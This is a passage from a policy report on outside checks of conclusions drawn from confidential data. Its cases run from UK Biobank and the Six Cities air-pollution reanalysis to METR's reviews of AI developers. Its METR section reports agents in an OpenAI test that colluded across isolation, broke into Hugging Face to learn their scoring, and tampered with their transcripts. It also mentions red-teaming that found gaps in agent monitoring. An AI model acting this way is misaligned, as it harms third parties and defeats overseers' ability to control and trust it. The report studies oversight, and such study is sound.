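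The estimate also depends on how people use the platform. UK Biobank lets thousands of teams explore the data freely and take away whatever they produce, which creates many files. An outside check of an oversight body's evidence might involve five people and one report. Output checking would then cost very little, and most of the money would go to vetting, secure rooms and the time of staff who understand the evidence well enough to judge what is sensitive.

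Some researchers worried that the reaction would go too far. A scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre said that treating every researcher as a risk would stifle the science, but thought the committee had avoided this. The April theft partly supports a middle position, because honest researchers in other environments already put up with the control that was missing.

### Who cannot get in

Secure environments protect data partly by refusing people access, for reasons that have little to do with whether those people are trustworthy.

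Location is the most common restriction on access, as in the ONS ban on logging in from abroad. Genomics England, which holds the genetic data of NHS patients, admits overseas researchers only from countries that meet the conditions in its *Privacy notice*. Our Future Health reviews the country where a researcher and their organisation are based. UK Biobank was more open and excluded only countries that were under sanctions or did not comply with international regulations. In 2019 it held a meeting in Beijing to encourage Chinese researchers to apply. After April, British custodians are likely to become stricter about location, and the July guidance singles out overseas applications for attention. Yet the person who raised the alarm was apparently also a researcher in China.

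UK Biobank requires every user to belong to a recognised research organisation with a record of legitimate health research, so independent experts and journalists cannot get access, however capable they are. The rule exists because an employer can sign a contract and lose its access, but it also gives employers a veto over who may see the data. Under the reopening conditions, even a doctoral student whose paperwork is in order may have to wait because another group at the same university never confirmed that it had deleted its data from an old project.

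Money is a smaller obstacle here. Researchers pay for access and computing time, and a Wellcome grant helps with the computing. The closure was hardest on people with short contracts, who could not wait seven months for a result.

These exclusions are tolerable in medical research, where it rarely matters which competent team does a study, but they would weaken a check on a public body's conclusions. If the only people who qualify work for institutions that depend on the body's goodwill, or come from the country whose government runs it, others have less reason to believe their findings.

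### How the volunteers reacted

UK Biobank wrote to about 425,000 volunteers after the theft, and any of them could withdraw without giving a reason. By 22 May, 276 had asked to withdraw and 158 had confirmed, or about one in 2,700 of the volunteers contacted. Nine changed their minds after speaking to staff, and most of the rest had not yet decided. The charity received 1,716 calls and emails about the incident.

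For comparison, UK Biobank reports 31 confirmed withdrawals after earlier press reports about insurance companies' use of the data, and 166 after reports about use by researchers in China. Surprisingly, approved access by people some volunteers objected to therefore led to about as many withdrawals as an actual theft. The numbers are small, and the theft also involved China, so the figures don't cleanly separate concern about who uses the data from concern about security. They do fit Ritchie and Tava's impression from the Australian consultation that people care a great deal about who uses data and why, and not only about whether the system is secure.

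The committee thought timing affected the volunteers' mood more than anything else. Those who learned of the theft from the news before UK Biobank contacted them reacted worst, and the tone improved once they had heard from UK Biobank directly. UK Biobank had suggested that volunteers should not be told before ministers told Parliament, and the government had agreed. The emails then took four days to send and the letters another week. The committee wants UK Biobank to be able to contact everyone on the same day.

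The low withdrawal rate does not necessarily mean that participants approve. They volunteered for medical research, many of them nearly twenty years ago, and may have stayed because they still believe in it. Withdrawing also would not retrieve a copy that had already been sold. People whose tax or school records are held in a research environment never volunteered and usually can't withdraw, so their views could be quite different. Only surveys or citizens' juries with a cross-section of the public could reveal those views.

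Campaigners also object that the penalties fall on researchers and seldom on the organisations in charge. In *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), medConfidential complains that patients' choices about their records are being worked around and that HDR UK, which it holds responsible, faces no consequences. medConfidential is a campaign group with a long-standing position, but events at the charity UK Biobank fit the general complaint. Four hospitals lost their access within weeks, while UK Biobank, which had left data exports unchecked, investigated itself.

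## Cases where outsiders checked conclusions against withheld data

The committee that examined UK Biobank's conduct consisted of people who already held posts there. In 1997, by contrast, Harvard University asked an outside institute to organise a check of research on air pollution. Two studies, one of them Harvard's, had linked fine particles in city air to early death, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had relied partly on them for a new pollution limit. Companies and members of Congress were pressing for the data, but the researchers had promised the participants confidentiality, so Harvard wanted the check done without publishing the records.

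### Critics on the panel

The Harvard Six Cities Study followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years from the mid-1970s. The other study used the American Cancer Society's records on 552,138 adults in 154 cities between 1982 and 1989. Critics suspected that smoking or lack of exercise explained some of the deaths, and complained that the pollution measurements covered too few years. Some people also argued that the public should be able to see any federally funded data.

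Harvard asked the Health Effects Institute to arrange a check of its study, and the American Cancer Society later made the same request. The institute is a research body that usually gets half its money from EPA and half from companies that make or sell vehicles and engines. Its *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study* (2000) describes how the institute chose the checkers. The institute first appointed nine scientists to oversee the work. It excluded anyone who had worked on either study, but not people who had taken a public position on the pollution limit. Two of the nine, Suresh Moolgavkar and Sverre Vedal, had published criticisms of the evidence. Mobil, General Motors, the American Lung Association and the United Auto Workers union had people on a separate advisory board.

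Thirteen teams from the United States, Canada and Europe applied to do the analysis. The panel considered whether applicants had done research to support one side of the argument over the limit, worked closely with the original researchers, or helped write EPA's own review of the science. It chose a group from Canadian universities led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa.

Everyone involved signed an agreement in March 1998 that Krewski's team would get the complete records, keep them in a dedicated secure computing facility, and return or destroy every copy at the end. The team could publish all its methods and results, but it needed the original researchers' written consent to show the records to anyone else. The original researchers supplied documents and answered questions but took no part in the reanalysis. They had the right to publish comments alongside it.

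### Tracing the records

A separate team of auditors, led by Kristin Hoover, drew 250 questionnaires and 250 death certificates at random from each study and compared them with the electronic files. At Harvard, one questionnaire and two certificates were missing. The auditors also found that a programming error had ended the follow-up of some participants too early. The error removed about 1% of the total observation time and affected two of the less polluted cities most.

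The American Cancer Society's records were in worse condition. The society had destroyed the paper originals after microfilming them and lost its follow-up records when it moved from New York to Atlanta. Eight of the 250 death certificates were missing, and one of the others belonged to the wrong person.

If 1% of a study's death certificates were false, a random sample of 250 would have a 92% chance of including at least one. If only 0.1% were false, the chance would be 22%. The audit is good evidence against widespread fabrication, and a handful of false records could hardly have changed the results of either study. An oversight body's conclusion might depend on two or three test results out of a few hundred, so checkers would have to go through all the results.

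No sample of the analysed records could have revealed the largest error, because the people concerned were missing from the file. Krewski's team applied the published exclusions again to the society's full list of 1.2 million people and counted 56,558 deaths, compared with 51,137 in the published study. Programming errors, which the society had also noticed, had dropped 5,421 deaths among women, almost a tenth of the total. Restoring them made no material difference to the results. The team could do this part of the completeness check only because the society gave it the full list.

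The pollution measurements were harder to check. Harvard's original database no longer existed, and nobody could find a record of the rules for discarding doubtful readings. The auditors worked out that the original researchers had applied one such rule in only some years, which could have shifted the average for Topeka by 15%. The cancer society study had no raw pollution data to audit. Krewski's team built its own dataset for that study from historical measurements and got essentially the same results. It could do this because other people had measured the air in the same cities at the time. An AI oversight body may be the only organisation that has tested a particular version of a model, in which case nobody could reconstruct lost test results from another source.

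### The estimates before and after

A relative risk of 1.26 means that people in the most polluted city died at a 26% higher rate than people in the least polluted one, after the researchers allowed for other differences such as smoking.

| | Six Cities Study | American Cancer Society study |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in fine particles between the most and least polluted cities | 18.6 µg/m³ | 24.5 µg/m³ |
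| Relative risk of death, original study | 1.26 | 1.17 |
| Relative risk of death, reanalysis | 1.28 | 1.18 |

These figures come from a reproduction check. Krewski's team then spent most of its effort on an inference check. The team added information the original researchers had collected but not used, including exercise, lung function and marital status, and the link between pollution and death hardly changed.

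Some other tests weakened the link. In the Six Cities data, it became much smaller, though still statistically significant, once the analysis allowed for the general fall in pollution during the study. In the larger study, the link shrank when the team accounted for similarities between neighbouring cities, and again when they included sulphur dioxide, another pollutant. The risk also seemed greater for people who had not finished high school. The team concluded that fine particles might be only one of several pollutants responsible. The institute's reviewers agreed, adding that no single study of this kind could establish a cause.

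The exercise took more than three years, from Harvard's letter in April 1997 to publication in July 2000. It was a much better check than a quick look at the data would have given either side, because critics helped set the questions, the analysts saw nearly everything that still existed, and the published report included results that were awkward for the original researchers.

### Why demands for public data continued

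The reanalysis did not end the dispute, and some critics used it to support their case. *The EPA's Secret Science*, a Fox News opinion piece, argues that the exercise data must be poor because they show no difference in death rates between inactive people and heavy exercisers. It also complains that the cancer society had 70,000 volunteers collect its data by questioning their own friends, neighbours and relatives. Krewski's team could test what the society had done with the answers, but not whether people had answered truthfully in 1982.

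Other opponents objected to the secrecy itself, so no choice of checkers could have satisfied them. They also had money at stake, since the findings led to rules that were expensive for power companies. According to Harvard Magazine's *Air quality's critical impact on U.S. mortality rates*, a Harvard-affiliated group studied the question again in 2017 using Medicare records, which are easier for other researchers to obtain. The group again found that fine particles raised death rates, even at levels below the legal limit.

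EPA nevertheless proposed a rule in April 2018 on the use of studies whose data were not public. The Environmental Defense Fund, which opposed the rule, writes in *EPA Wipes Trump-Era Censored Science Rule from the Books* that the rule would have restricted the agency's use of such studies even where privacy law prohibited publishing the data. If so, a confidential reanalysis would not have satisfied the rule. The final rule appeared on 6 January 2021, according to EPA's timeline, and a federal court in Montana struck it down less than a month later. EPA formally removed it that May in *Strengthening Transparency in Pivotal Science Underlying Significant Regulatory Actions* (2021).

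President Trump returned to the subject in May 2025 with an executive order, *Restoring Gold Standard Science* (2025). It directs agencies to publish the data behind influential scientific findings, but only data "within the agency's possession", so records that a university holds and has never given to an agency seem to fall outside the order. The order also makes exceptions for sensitive personal information and business secrets, and the Department of Justice's *New Executive Order on “Gold Standard Science”* confirms that existing legal exemptions for privacy and commercial confidentiality still apply. EPA's *Implementation of Gold Standard Science* (2026) lists eleven activities under the order, such as renewing the charters of advisory committees, and none requires researchers to publish their data.

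By then the argument had moved from who could see the data to how precise EPA's estimates were. E&E News' *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule* reports that, in a rule on power plant turbines, EPA stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of cutting fine particles because it thought its earlier estimates had given a "false sense of precision". Publishing medical records would not settle that objection. The limit on fine particles has survived. In June 2026 a federal appeals court upheld a stricter version, 9 µg/m³ instead of 12, and refused the agency's request to cancel it, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*.

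A confidential check can rebut the charge that the figures are wrong, but it is much less likely to persuade people whose real objection is to the decision's consequences. An AI oversight body would face some opponents of this kind whether it approved a model or blocked it.

### A certificate for French research

Few disputes justify three years' work by a specially chosen team. France has a smaller, routine service for checking research based on confidential government records. CASD, the French secure data centre, holds the records, and cascad (Certification Agency for Scientific Code and Data), an independent non-profit agency, checks the results. CASD's *Call for projects* lists the national research centre CNRS, the business school HEC Paris and the University of Orléans among cascad's funders.

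The service began in 2019. According to cascad's *Guidelines for Authors* (2019), an author who wants a certificate sends cascad a draft paper, the code that produces every table and figure, and instructions for running it. The data stay at CASD, and the body that controls access to them, usually the national statistical secrecy committee, must authorise the review. A cascad reviewer then runs the code on the same confidential records and compares the results with the draft. The reviewer works in a separate secure environment, which should expose code that depends on a forgotten file in the author's workspace. CASD reports more than 30 certifications since the pilot.

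CASD's *Reproducibility Certification* and a conference paper about the service, *Increasing Trust in Research with Third-Party Reproducibility Certification*, both make clear that this is only a reproduction check. A study like Dr Hall's could earn a certificate even if its comparison group was badly chosen. The certificate would not cover analyses the author had tried and abandoned, or show whether the government department had supplied all its records.

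Authors decide whether to ask for a certificate, and those who doubt their code have little reason to ask. The certificates are therefore evidence about the 30 or so papers that have them, but not about the rest of the research at CASD.

Even so, this is the easiest model for an AI oversight body to copy. An outside reviewer could finish quickly, without learning much beyond the file. But the body might present the certificate as support for its decision, when the reviewer had confirmed only the arithmetic.

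### Half of Facebook's American users

Social Science One, a group of academics, worked with Facebook to give researchers data on how people shared links. The dataset summarised 38 million web addresses that users had shared publicly more than 100 times between January 2017 and July 2019. According to infoDOCKET's *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset Now Available For Academic Research*, it contained more than 10 trillion numbers, and Facebook had processed about a billion gigabytes of raw data to make it. Researchers received the summary, so they had to trust that Facebook had processed the raw data correctly.

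The researchers knew about some of the dataset's limitations. Allen's *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data* (2021) analyzed the bias from leaving out links with fewer than 100 public shares. A few weeks after it was published, on 10 September, Facebook announced a much larger omission. According to an addendum to the paper, the company had accidentally excluded American users with no detectable political leaning, about half of its users in the country.

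The omission was especially damaging because many of the researchers were studying political misinformation. The Social Science Research Council's *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021) notes that the data included only people who had engaged with political pages enough for Facebook to guess their politics. These people may well react to false political stories differently from people who ignore politics. According to The Independent, researchers had used the data for two years without knowing about the omission. Business Insider reported that nearly 50 researchers were affected, and quoted one of them, Cody Buntain, as saying that they should have trusted Facebook less and demanded more proof that the data were valid. Facebook apologised and promised to correct the data.

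Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino found the error by noticing that the dataset did not match figures Facebook had published separately in its "Widely Viewed Content Report", according to Tech News Day's *Facebook Provides Researchers Probing Site Incomplete Data* (2021). He needed that second source because better statistical methods would not have revealed the error from the dataset alone. The auditors of the cancer society study also needed a second source, because they could not have found the missing women in a sample of the remaining participants.

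Giglietto's method worked because the omission was a mistake. A company that wanted to mislead researchers could have made the two sets of figures agree. That is harder if somebody else holds one set, or if the company published one before it knew anyone would compare the two.

### Independence by permission

For the 2020 US election, Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, let outside academics help design experiments on users who consented. The project began with Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, professors who already chaired committees at Social Science One. They selected 15 more researchers. The company did not pay any of the academics, and Facebook (2020) promised not to restrict their questions or conclusions. The researchers would record their study plans in advance and publish the results in journals anyone could read.

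The first papers came out in July 2023. In some experiments, researchers changed what participants saw in their feeds or removed reshared content. Neither change reduced political polarisation during the election, and removing reshared content left participants knowing less about politics. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) says the outside researchers had full operational and intellectual independence throughout.

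Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, the project's independent observer, published an assessment of it in *Science*. He called the studies rigorous, carefully checked and trustworthy. But he concluded that the project was not a model for future collaborations, because the researchers had "independence by permission" from Meta, as he discusses in Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

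Meta held all the data and gave the researchers only certain kinds, according to UW–Madison's *Facebook's Algorithm Is ‘Influential’ but Doesn't Necessarily Change Beliefs, Researchers Say*, a summary of press coverage. Meta could also influence the order of the work. Wagner says in UW–Madison's *Does social media polarize voters?* that its staff expected the feed experiments to show small effects and pushed for those papers to come first. He thought this could be read as an attempt to make the first headlines reassuring when governments were considering new rules for social media.

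UW–Madison's *How Facebook does (and doesn't) shape political views* reports, though, that Wagner found Meta mostly kept its promises. The researchers said they had the final say over their papers' conclusions. Meta's claim of full independence is therefore roughly true of the conclusions but misleading about the project as a whole. A company can keep every promise about what researchers may publish and still greatly influence what they study and when.

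The researchers also had no control over how Meta described their work. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote that the experiments added to evidence that the main features of its platforms do not by themselves cause harmful polarisation. Some of the academics disagreed with the company's account of their results, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of Social Media Research*. The experiments lasted for part of one election, and the participants had already used social media for years, so the results were weak evidence about its long-term effects.

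Wagner's role is worth copying. Readers of the published papers would find careful research but could not know that Meta had pushed for some of them to appear first. An observer who attends the meetings can report this kind of pressure without seeing or revealing confidential data. A body that agreed to outside checks could admit such an observer at little extra cost, but someone else would have to choose the observer.

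### A regulator that approves the researchers

Facebook could decide who received data because no law required it to share any. Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act introduced a duty to share data for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers can request internal data to study risks to society, such as threats to elections or children's health, and the platforms' attempts to reduce them.

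Each EU country has an independent authority called a Digital Services Coordinator. The coordinators, rather than the platforms, assess applications and decide who becomes a "vetted researcher", according to guidance from the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán (*DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions*, 2025). The coordinator also sets the technical, legal and organisational conditions under which the platform must provide the data (Agence Europe, *European Commission details procedures for researchers to access data from major platforms*), so it can require a secure facility. If a request would expose trade secrets or seriously weaken a platform's security, the platform can ask for changes, but it must suggest another way to meet the researchers' needs, and the coordinator decides.

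Researchers can only request data they know exist. The European Commission's *Commission adopts delegated act on data access under the Digital Services Act* describes rules from July 2025 that require platforms to publish information to help applicants and to document the data they hand over. These rules make missing data easier to notice, although the platforms still write the documents.

Progress has been slow. Coordinators began assessing the first applications on 29 October 2025, according to Medienrat (2025), the media regulator for Belgium's German-speaking community. In February 2026 they were still assessing the first wave, and Brandstätter (2026) expected early decisions during the year, in *EU's platform data-access system enters crucial test phase*. Some applicants had already been rejected by March, when Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) described their own rejection in *If at first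 you don't succeed* and offered advice to others.

On 19 May, almost seven months after the system opened, the European Commission and several coordinators met the platforms to help launch the first data requests from vetted researchers (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). It is unclear whether any researcher had received data by late 2026, so Article 40 is evidence that a legislature can take the choice of researchers away from the data holder, but not yet that doing so leads to better research.

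The parallel with AI is also incomplete. Under Article 40, a public authority approves researchers who want to study a private company. If researchers wanted to check the authority's own conclusions, the authority would have an interest in who looked and what they saw, as Facebook once did. For checks on an AI oversight body, some other institution would need to approve the researchers, such as a court, a parliamentary committee or an audit office.

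### Data from the test-ban monitors

The closest example from an international verification body is the CTBTO, the Vienna-based organisation that monitors the global ban on nuclear tests. Its network of more than 300 facilities records vibrations in the ground, sound waves in the oceans, very low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases. Its International Data Centre analyses the recordings and sends both the raw data and its analysis to member states.

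The public cannot download this archive, but since 2011 outside scientists have been able to apply to use it through the virtual Data Exploitation Centre (vDEC). CTBTO's *For Researchers and Experts* lists the permitted uses as research that helps develop the monitoring system and other purposes set out in a no-cost contract. Staff at the International Data Centre review each application, and CTBTO tells applicants to allow two to four weeks. Approved scientists can publish new findings, and CTBTO's *vDec* mentions studies of climate change and tsunami warnings.

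The organisation benefits too. *Civil and Scientific applications of CTBTO infrasound technology* (2019), a conference paper, says that independent evaluation has improved the quality of the data and that outside research is expected to help distinguish explosions from other signals. A scientist with access to vDEC could rerun an analysis or try a different method on the same recordings, so it can support both reproduction and inference checks.

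CTBTO does not issue verdicts, so this is not really a system for checking them. CTBTO's *International Data Centre* explains that the data belong to the member states, which decide whether a suspicious event was a nuclear explosion. The staff who approve scientists therefore have less to fear from them than an AI regulator would have from someone reviewing its decision to release a model. They could still turn away an awkward applicant, and the limits on what the data may be used for might give them a reason.

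Missing data is less of a worry in the Vienna case than in the others. Every member state has the right to all the raw data, so the organisation could not easily remove a recording without some government noticing. Universities and national geological surveys also have seismometers that pick up large underground explosions, so an outsider could make the kind of independent comparison that exposed Facebook's mistake.

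### The secrecy of nuclear inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has no equivalent of vDEC for its nuclear safeguards, the inspections that check whether countries are diverting nuclear material to weapons. Its standard agreement with states, INFCIRC/153 (1972), requires it to protect commercial and industrial secrets. The agency may share specific information from inspections only with its governing board and with staff who need it for their work. It can publish summaries about nuclear material if the board and the states concerned agree.

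The difference comes largely from where each body gathers its evidence. The CTBTO can record a distant explosion without entering the country responsible. IAEA inspectors go inside nuclear plants and see designs, stocks and production methods, some of which could help another country build a weapon. States accept the inspections partly because the agency promises to keep what it learns confidential.

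Most of an AI oversight body's evidence would resemble the IAEA's, since it would come from inside companies and could be dangerous if it leaked. Companies might also be less frank with inspectors if they expected outsiders to read the evidence later. But unlike a sovereign state, a company usually cannot opt out of a law, so a legislature could make access for approved checkers a condition of doing business.

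The IAEA uses outsiders for one part of its work. Its inspectors wipe surfaces in nuclear plants with cotton cloths, and the agency sends some of these samples to laboratories in several member states under code numbers that hide where they came from. The laboratories measure traces of uranium or plutonium, and the agency can compare their results. This checks only the measurements, because the laboratories do not choose where the inspectors take samples or see the rest of the evidence behind the agency's conclusion.

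## Trials of outside access to AI developers' confidential material

The IAEA's laboratories measure coded samples and learn almost nothing about where they came from. Structured transparency applies the same idea to data and software by designing how information is shared so that a chosen party learns only the answer to an agreed question. Several online platforms and the AI developer Anthropic have tried it on a small scale. More often, AI developers have let a few outsiders read confidential records, an approach closer to a trusted research environment.

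A trusted research environment lets an approved person explore the records freely, and its main control is a check on whatever that person wants to take out. Structured transparency instead limits the computation, so the owner has less need to trust the outsider, who never sees the records. The outsider has to know the question beforehand, though. Someone reading a developer's test logs may notice that half the tests stopped early and ask why, but the failure rate alone would not reveal this. Structured transparency therefore suits a reproduction check much better than an inference check.

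### Sending code to a company's data

The non-profit OpenMined develops open-source software for this kind of access. The software is built around a Python library called PySyft. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a four-step method.

1. The owner puts the confidential data on a secure server and gives the researcher mock data, an invented file with the same structure.
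2. The researcher writes code, tests it on the mock data, and submits it with an explanation of the question.
3. The owner reviews the code and approves or refuses it.
4. The approved code runs on the real data, and the researcher receives the agreed answer.

Much like OpenMined, OpenSAFELY sends code to the data, in this case patient records, but its staff also check each result before release. OpenMined's basic method relies more on reviewing code before it runs. A data owner who approves code without considering earlier answers could still reveal a secret through differencing, in which someone compares the new answer with the earlier ones.

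The French video platform Dailymotion tried the method in 2023 as part of a project by the Christchurch Call, a coalition of governments, companies and civil society groups formed after the 2019 terrorist attack in New Zealand. Dailymotion supplied a dataset that linked each video's title and tags to how strongly the platform's algorithm recommended it. The outside researchers proposed to test whether the algorithm favoured sexually suggestive videos, and Dailymotion approved their code. They found that the algorithm did not disproportionately promote the most suggestive videos. Twitter and LinkedIn took part in similar trials.

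Dailymotion and the researchers avoided a long legal review because nobody outside the company saw the data. The trial is good evidence that outsiders can answer a real question this way. But Dailymotion prepared the dataset and approved the question. The answer was also reassuring, so nobody knows how the company would have treated an unfavourable one. The researchers had no second source that could have exposed an omission like the one in Facebook's data.

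Beers and Toner acknowledge that in every OpenMined project up to that point, owners could refuse any question. They want legislation as a backstop, and mention a proposed American law that would have the National Science Foundation vet research projects and require social media companies to supply the data. EU law now places a similar requirement on large platforms.

### Secrets on both sides

The developer and the evaluator of an AI model often both have secrets to protect. The developer wants to hide the model's weights, because anyone who copied them could run the model. The evaluator wants to hide its tests, because a developer who had seen them could train the model to pass, and because some questions, such as those about biological weapons, may be dangerous in themselves. Bucknall and colleagues (2025) call this the problem of mutual privacy and argue that current methods protect evaluators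 particularly badly. The developer can read any questions the evaluator sends to a model on the developer's servers, while running the model on the evaluator's own machines gives the evaluator the weights.

Confidential computing is a possible solution. Some chips can set aside a hardware-protected area, called a secure enclave, that even the machine's owner cannot read. In a step called attestation, the hardware signs a record of the software loaded in the enclave, and a separate service confirms that it matches what the developer and the evaluator expect. The developer then sends in the model, the evaluator sends in the tests, and a program that both have approved runs on them. Nobody enters the enclave, so there are no people to watch as there are in a trusted research environment.

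In 2024 OpenMined tested the idea with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues say they believe it was the first practical two-organisation test of the enclave in NVIDIA's H100, a chip widely used for AI. Each organisation kept its material on its own server and provided a mock version. A researcher wrote the evaluation code using the mock versions, and both organisations reviewed and signed it. The enclave then received the real files through an encrypted channel, ran the code and sent the results to the researcher. It then shut down and erased whatever was left. A shared log let both organisations review each action.

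The trial used no secret material. GPT-2, a public model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's model, and five rows from a public set of biology questions stood in for the institute's tests. With everyone on the same call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Transferring the files, running the evaluation and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. The participants spent the other 96% of the time preparing the computation and agreeing to it, even though neither side was risking confidential material. Lawyers and security staff would probably take much longer to agree to a computation on a model worth billions.

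Trask and colleagues tested whether two organisations could jointly approve a computation, and their trial settled the question only for an easy case. They did not test a large model spread across many chips, where the timing of messages between chips might leak information. They let the outside researcher see the model's full architecture. They also did not try to break into the enclave, although attackers had found weaknesses in several earlier kinds of enclave. Trask and colleagues list preventing leaks between chips and hiding the architecture as problems that still need research, so Beers and Toner are too optimistic when they write that the foundational research challenges "have already been addressed" and that only engineering remains.

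Attestation confirms which software ran, but not that the developer supplied the same model it sells to customers. When Beers and Toner wrote, OpenMined was still planning protection against a swapped model or deleted logs. Anthropic could also read the institute's evaluation code, though not its questions. OpenMined wants researchers to be able to hide their code too, but a model owner who cannot read the code will need another way to make sure it does not copy out the weights.

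### Six days at OpenAI

METR, an American non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, carried out the most detailed outside investigation so far of a developer's confidential records. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let two METR staff and a contractor from another research group, Redwood Research, investigate at its offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack seemed aimed at finding out how OpenAI would score the agents' test.

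OpenAI chose the dates the team could investigate, 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the records came from 7 July or later, and Fortune (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including what the agents did, how they reasoned, and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour, which was reasonable to ask but also the question most likely to produce an excuse.

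The list left out whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The team also could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, investigation or planned repairs, and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's systems was outside the agreed dates. A member of the public would probably care more about these questions than about most of the seven on the list. Accurate answers to all seven could still give little idea of how safe the company is.

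### A second look at the evidence

The team was supposed to spend two days at OpenAI. It first worked with about 285 transcripts, which recorded what individual agents did and how they reasoned. OpenAI had chosen them by searching for signs of the break-in. After METR pointed out the limitations of this selection, OpenAI invited the team back twice, for six days in all, and supplied an overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts chosen by a broader search. METR substantially expanded and revised its report as a result. If the investigators had been able to submit only code that OpenAI approved in advance, they might never have learned enough about the first selection to object to it.

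The investigators then partly checked whether their dataset was complete. OpenAI had also given them a copy of the agents' messages and files, more than 70,000 in total. They drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the message board. A sample of 100 was large enough for this check, because if the transcripts for 5% of the messages had been missing, the sample would have had only a 0.6% chance of including none of those messages. But many transcripts were incomplete, so the investigators estimated that they had slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

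This was a good test for accidental gaps but weaker evidence against deliberate ones, because OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts. The investigators could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR saw no sign of redaction. The agents had also altered small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, and the team could not rule out more skilful tampering.

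The team could not read all the transcripts. Many ran to several million tokens, the small units of text that AI models process, and a person would need roughly 50 hours to read one million. The team gave most of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model whose copies made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. It produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and often accepted the point of view of the agents it was examining. METR could not rule out that it had lied. OpenAI provided about $400,000 of free computing for this work. Checkers in a secure facility would have the same problem if the custodian supplied the only AI tools they could use.

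The team spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. It could not query the internal model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had closed that model to its own researchers as well.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and removed some figures and background on how it had trained the main model. METR paraphrased other passages and marked them as paraphrases. METR stated at the top of the text that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted. OpenAI also published its own account, which the investigators had not seen beforehand and did not verify.

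### Reading the private risk reports

Some developers publish risk reports in which they argue that their models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. They remove sensitive passages first, so the public cannot tell whether the missing evidence supports the argument. METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports with access to material that other readers do not get.

In its first such review, METR (2025) compared redacted and unredacted drafts and obtained more evidence from Anthropic in writing and in conversation. It judged the redactions justified on balance. The reviewers still had to assume that Anthropic answered many of their questions in good faith, and their methods would not have stopped a developer determined to mislead them. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered the model Claude Opus 4.6, concluded that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence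 clearly but that more analysis would help in some places.

A later review by METR (2026) is an example of an inference check. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but called the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to establish it. The reviewers relied partly on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including their own tests. Reproducing Anthropic's figures would not have revealed that the report's evidence was inadequate.

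The next reviews show how much a review depends on the reviewers' access. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. In October, Anthropic began to give a METR team what it called "employee-like access". METR used this broader access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

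The private report also gave detail that one of Anthropic's public statements left out. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged in the public version that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it thought the true figure was probably lower but could plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement fairly summarized Anthropic's best guess, but a reader could easily have imagined a figure of 1.3.

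METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers had to trust METR in turn. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine them. A second team with the same access might therefore reach a different conclusion, which is a strong reason to admit more than one team.

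Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also gave METR access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risks from AI agents that developers use internally. METR has also attacked safeguards directly, which gives better evidence than reading a company's description of them. According to METR, one of its staff spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses. A similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, with a Redwood researcher, also revealed new weaknesses.

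### Levels of assurance

These projects differ so much in depth that a reader learns very little from the phrase "independently reviewed". *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much an audit relies on trust. Each higher level requires deeper access to material such as the inner workings of models, training processes, records of computing use, governance records and interviews with staff.

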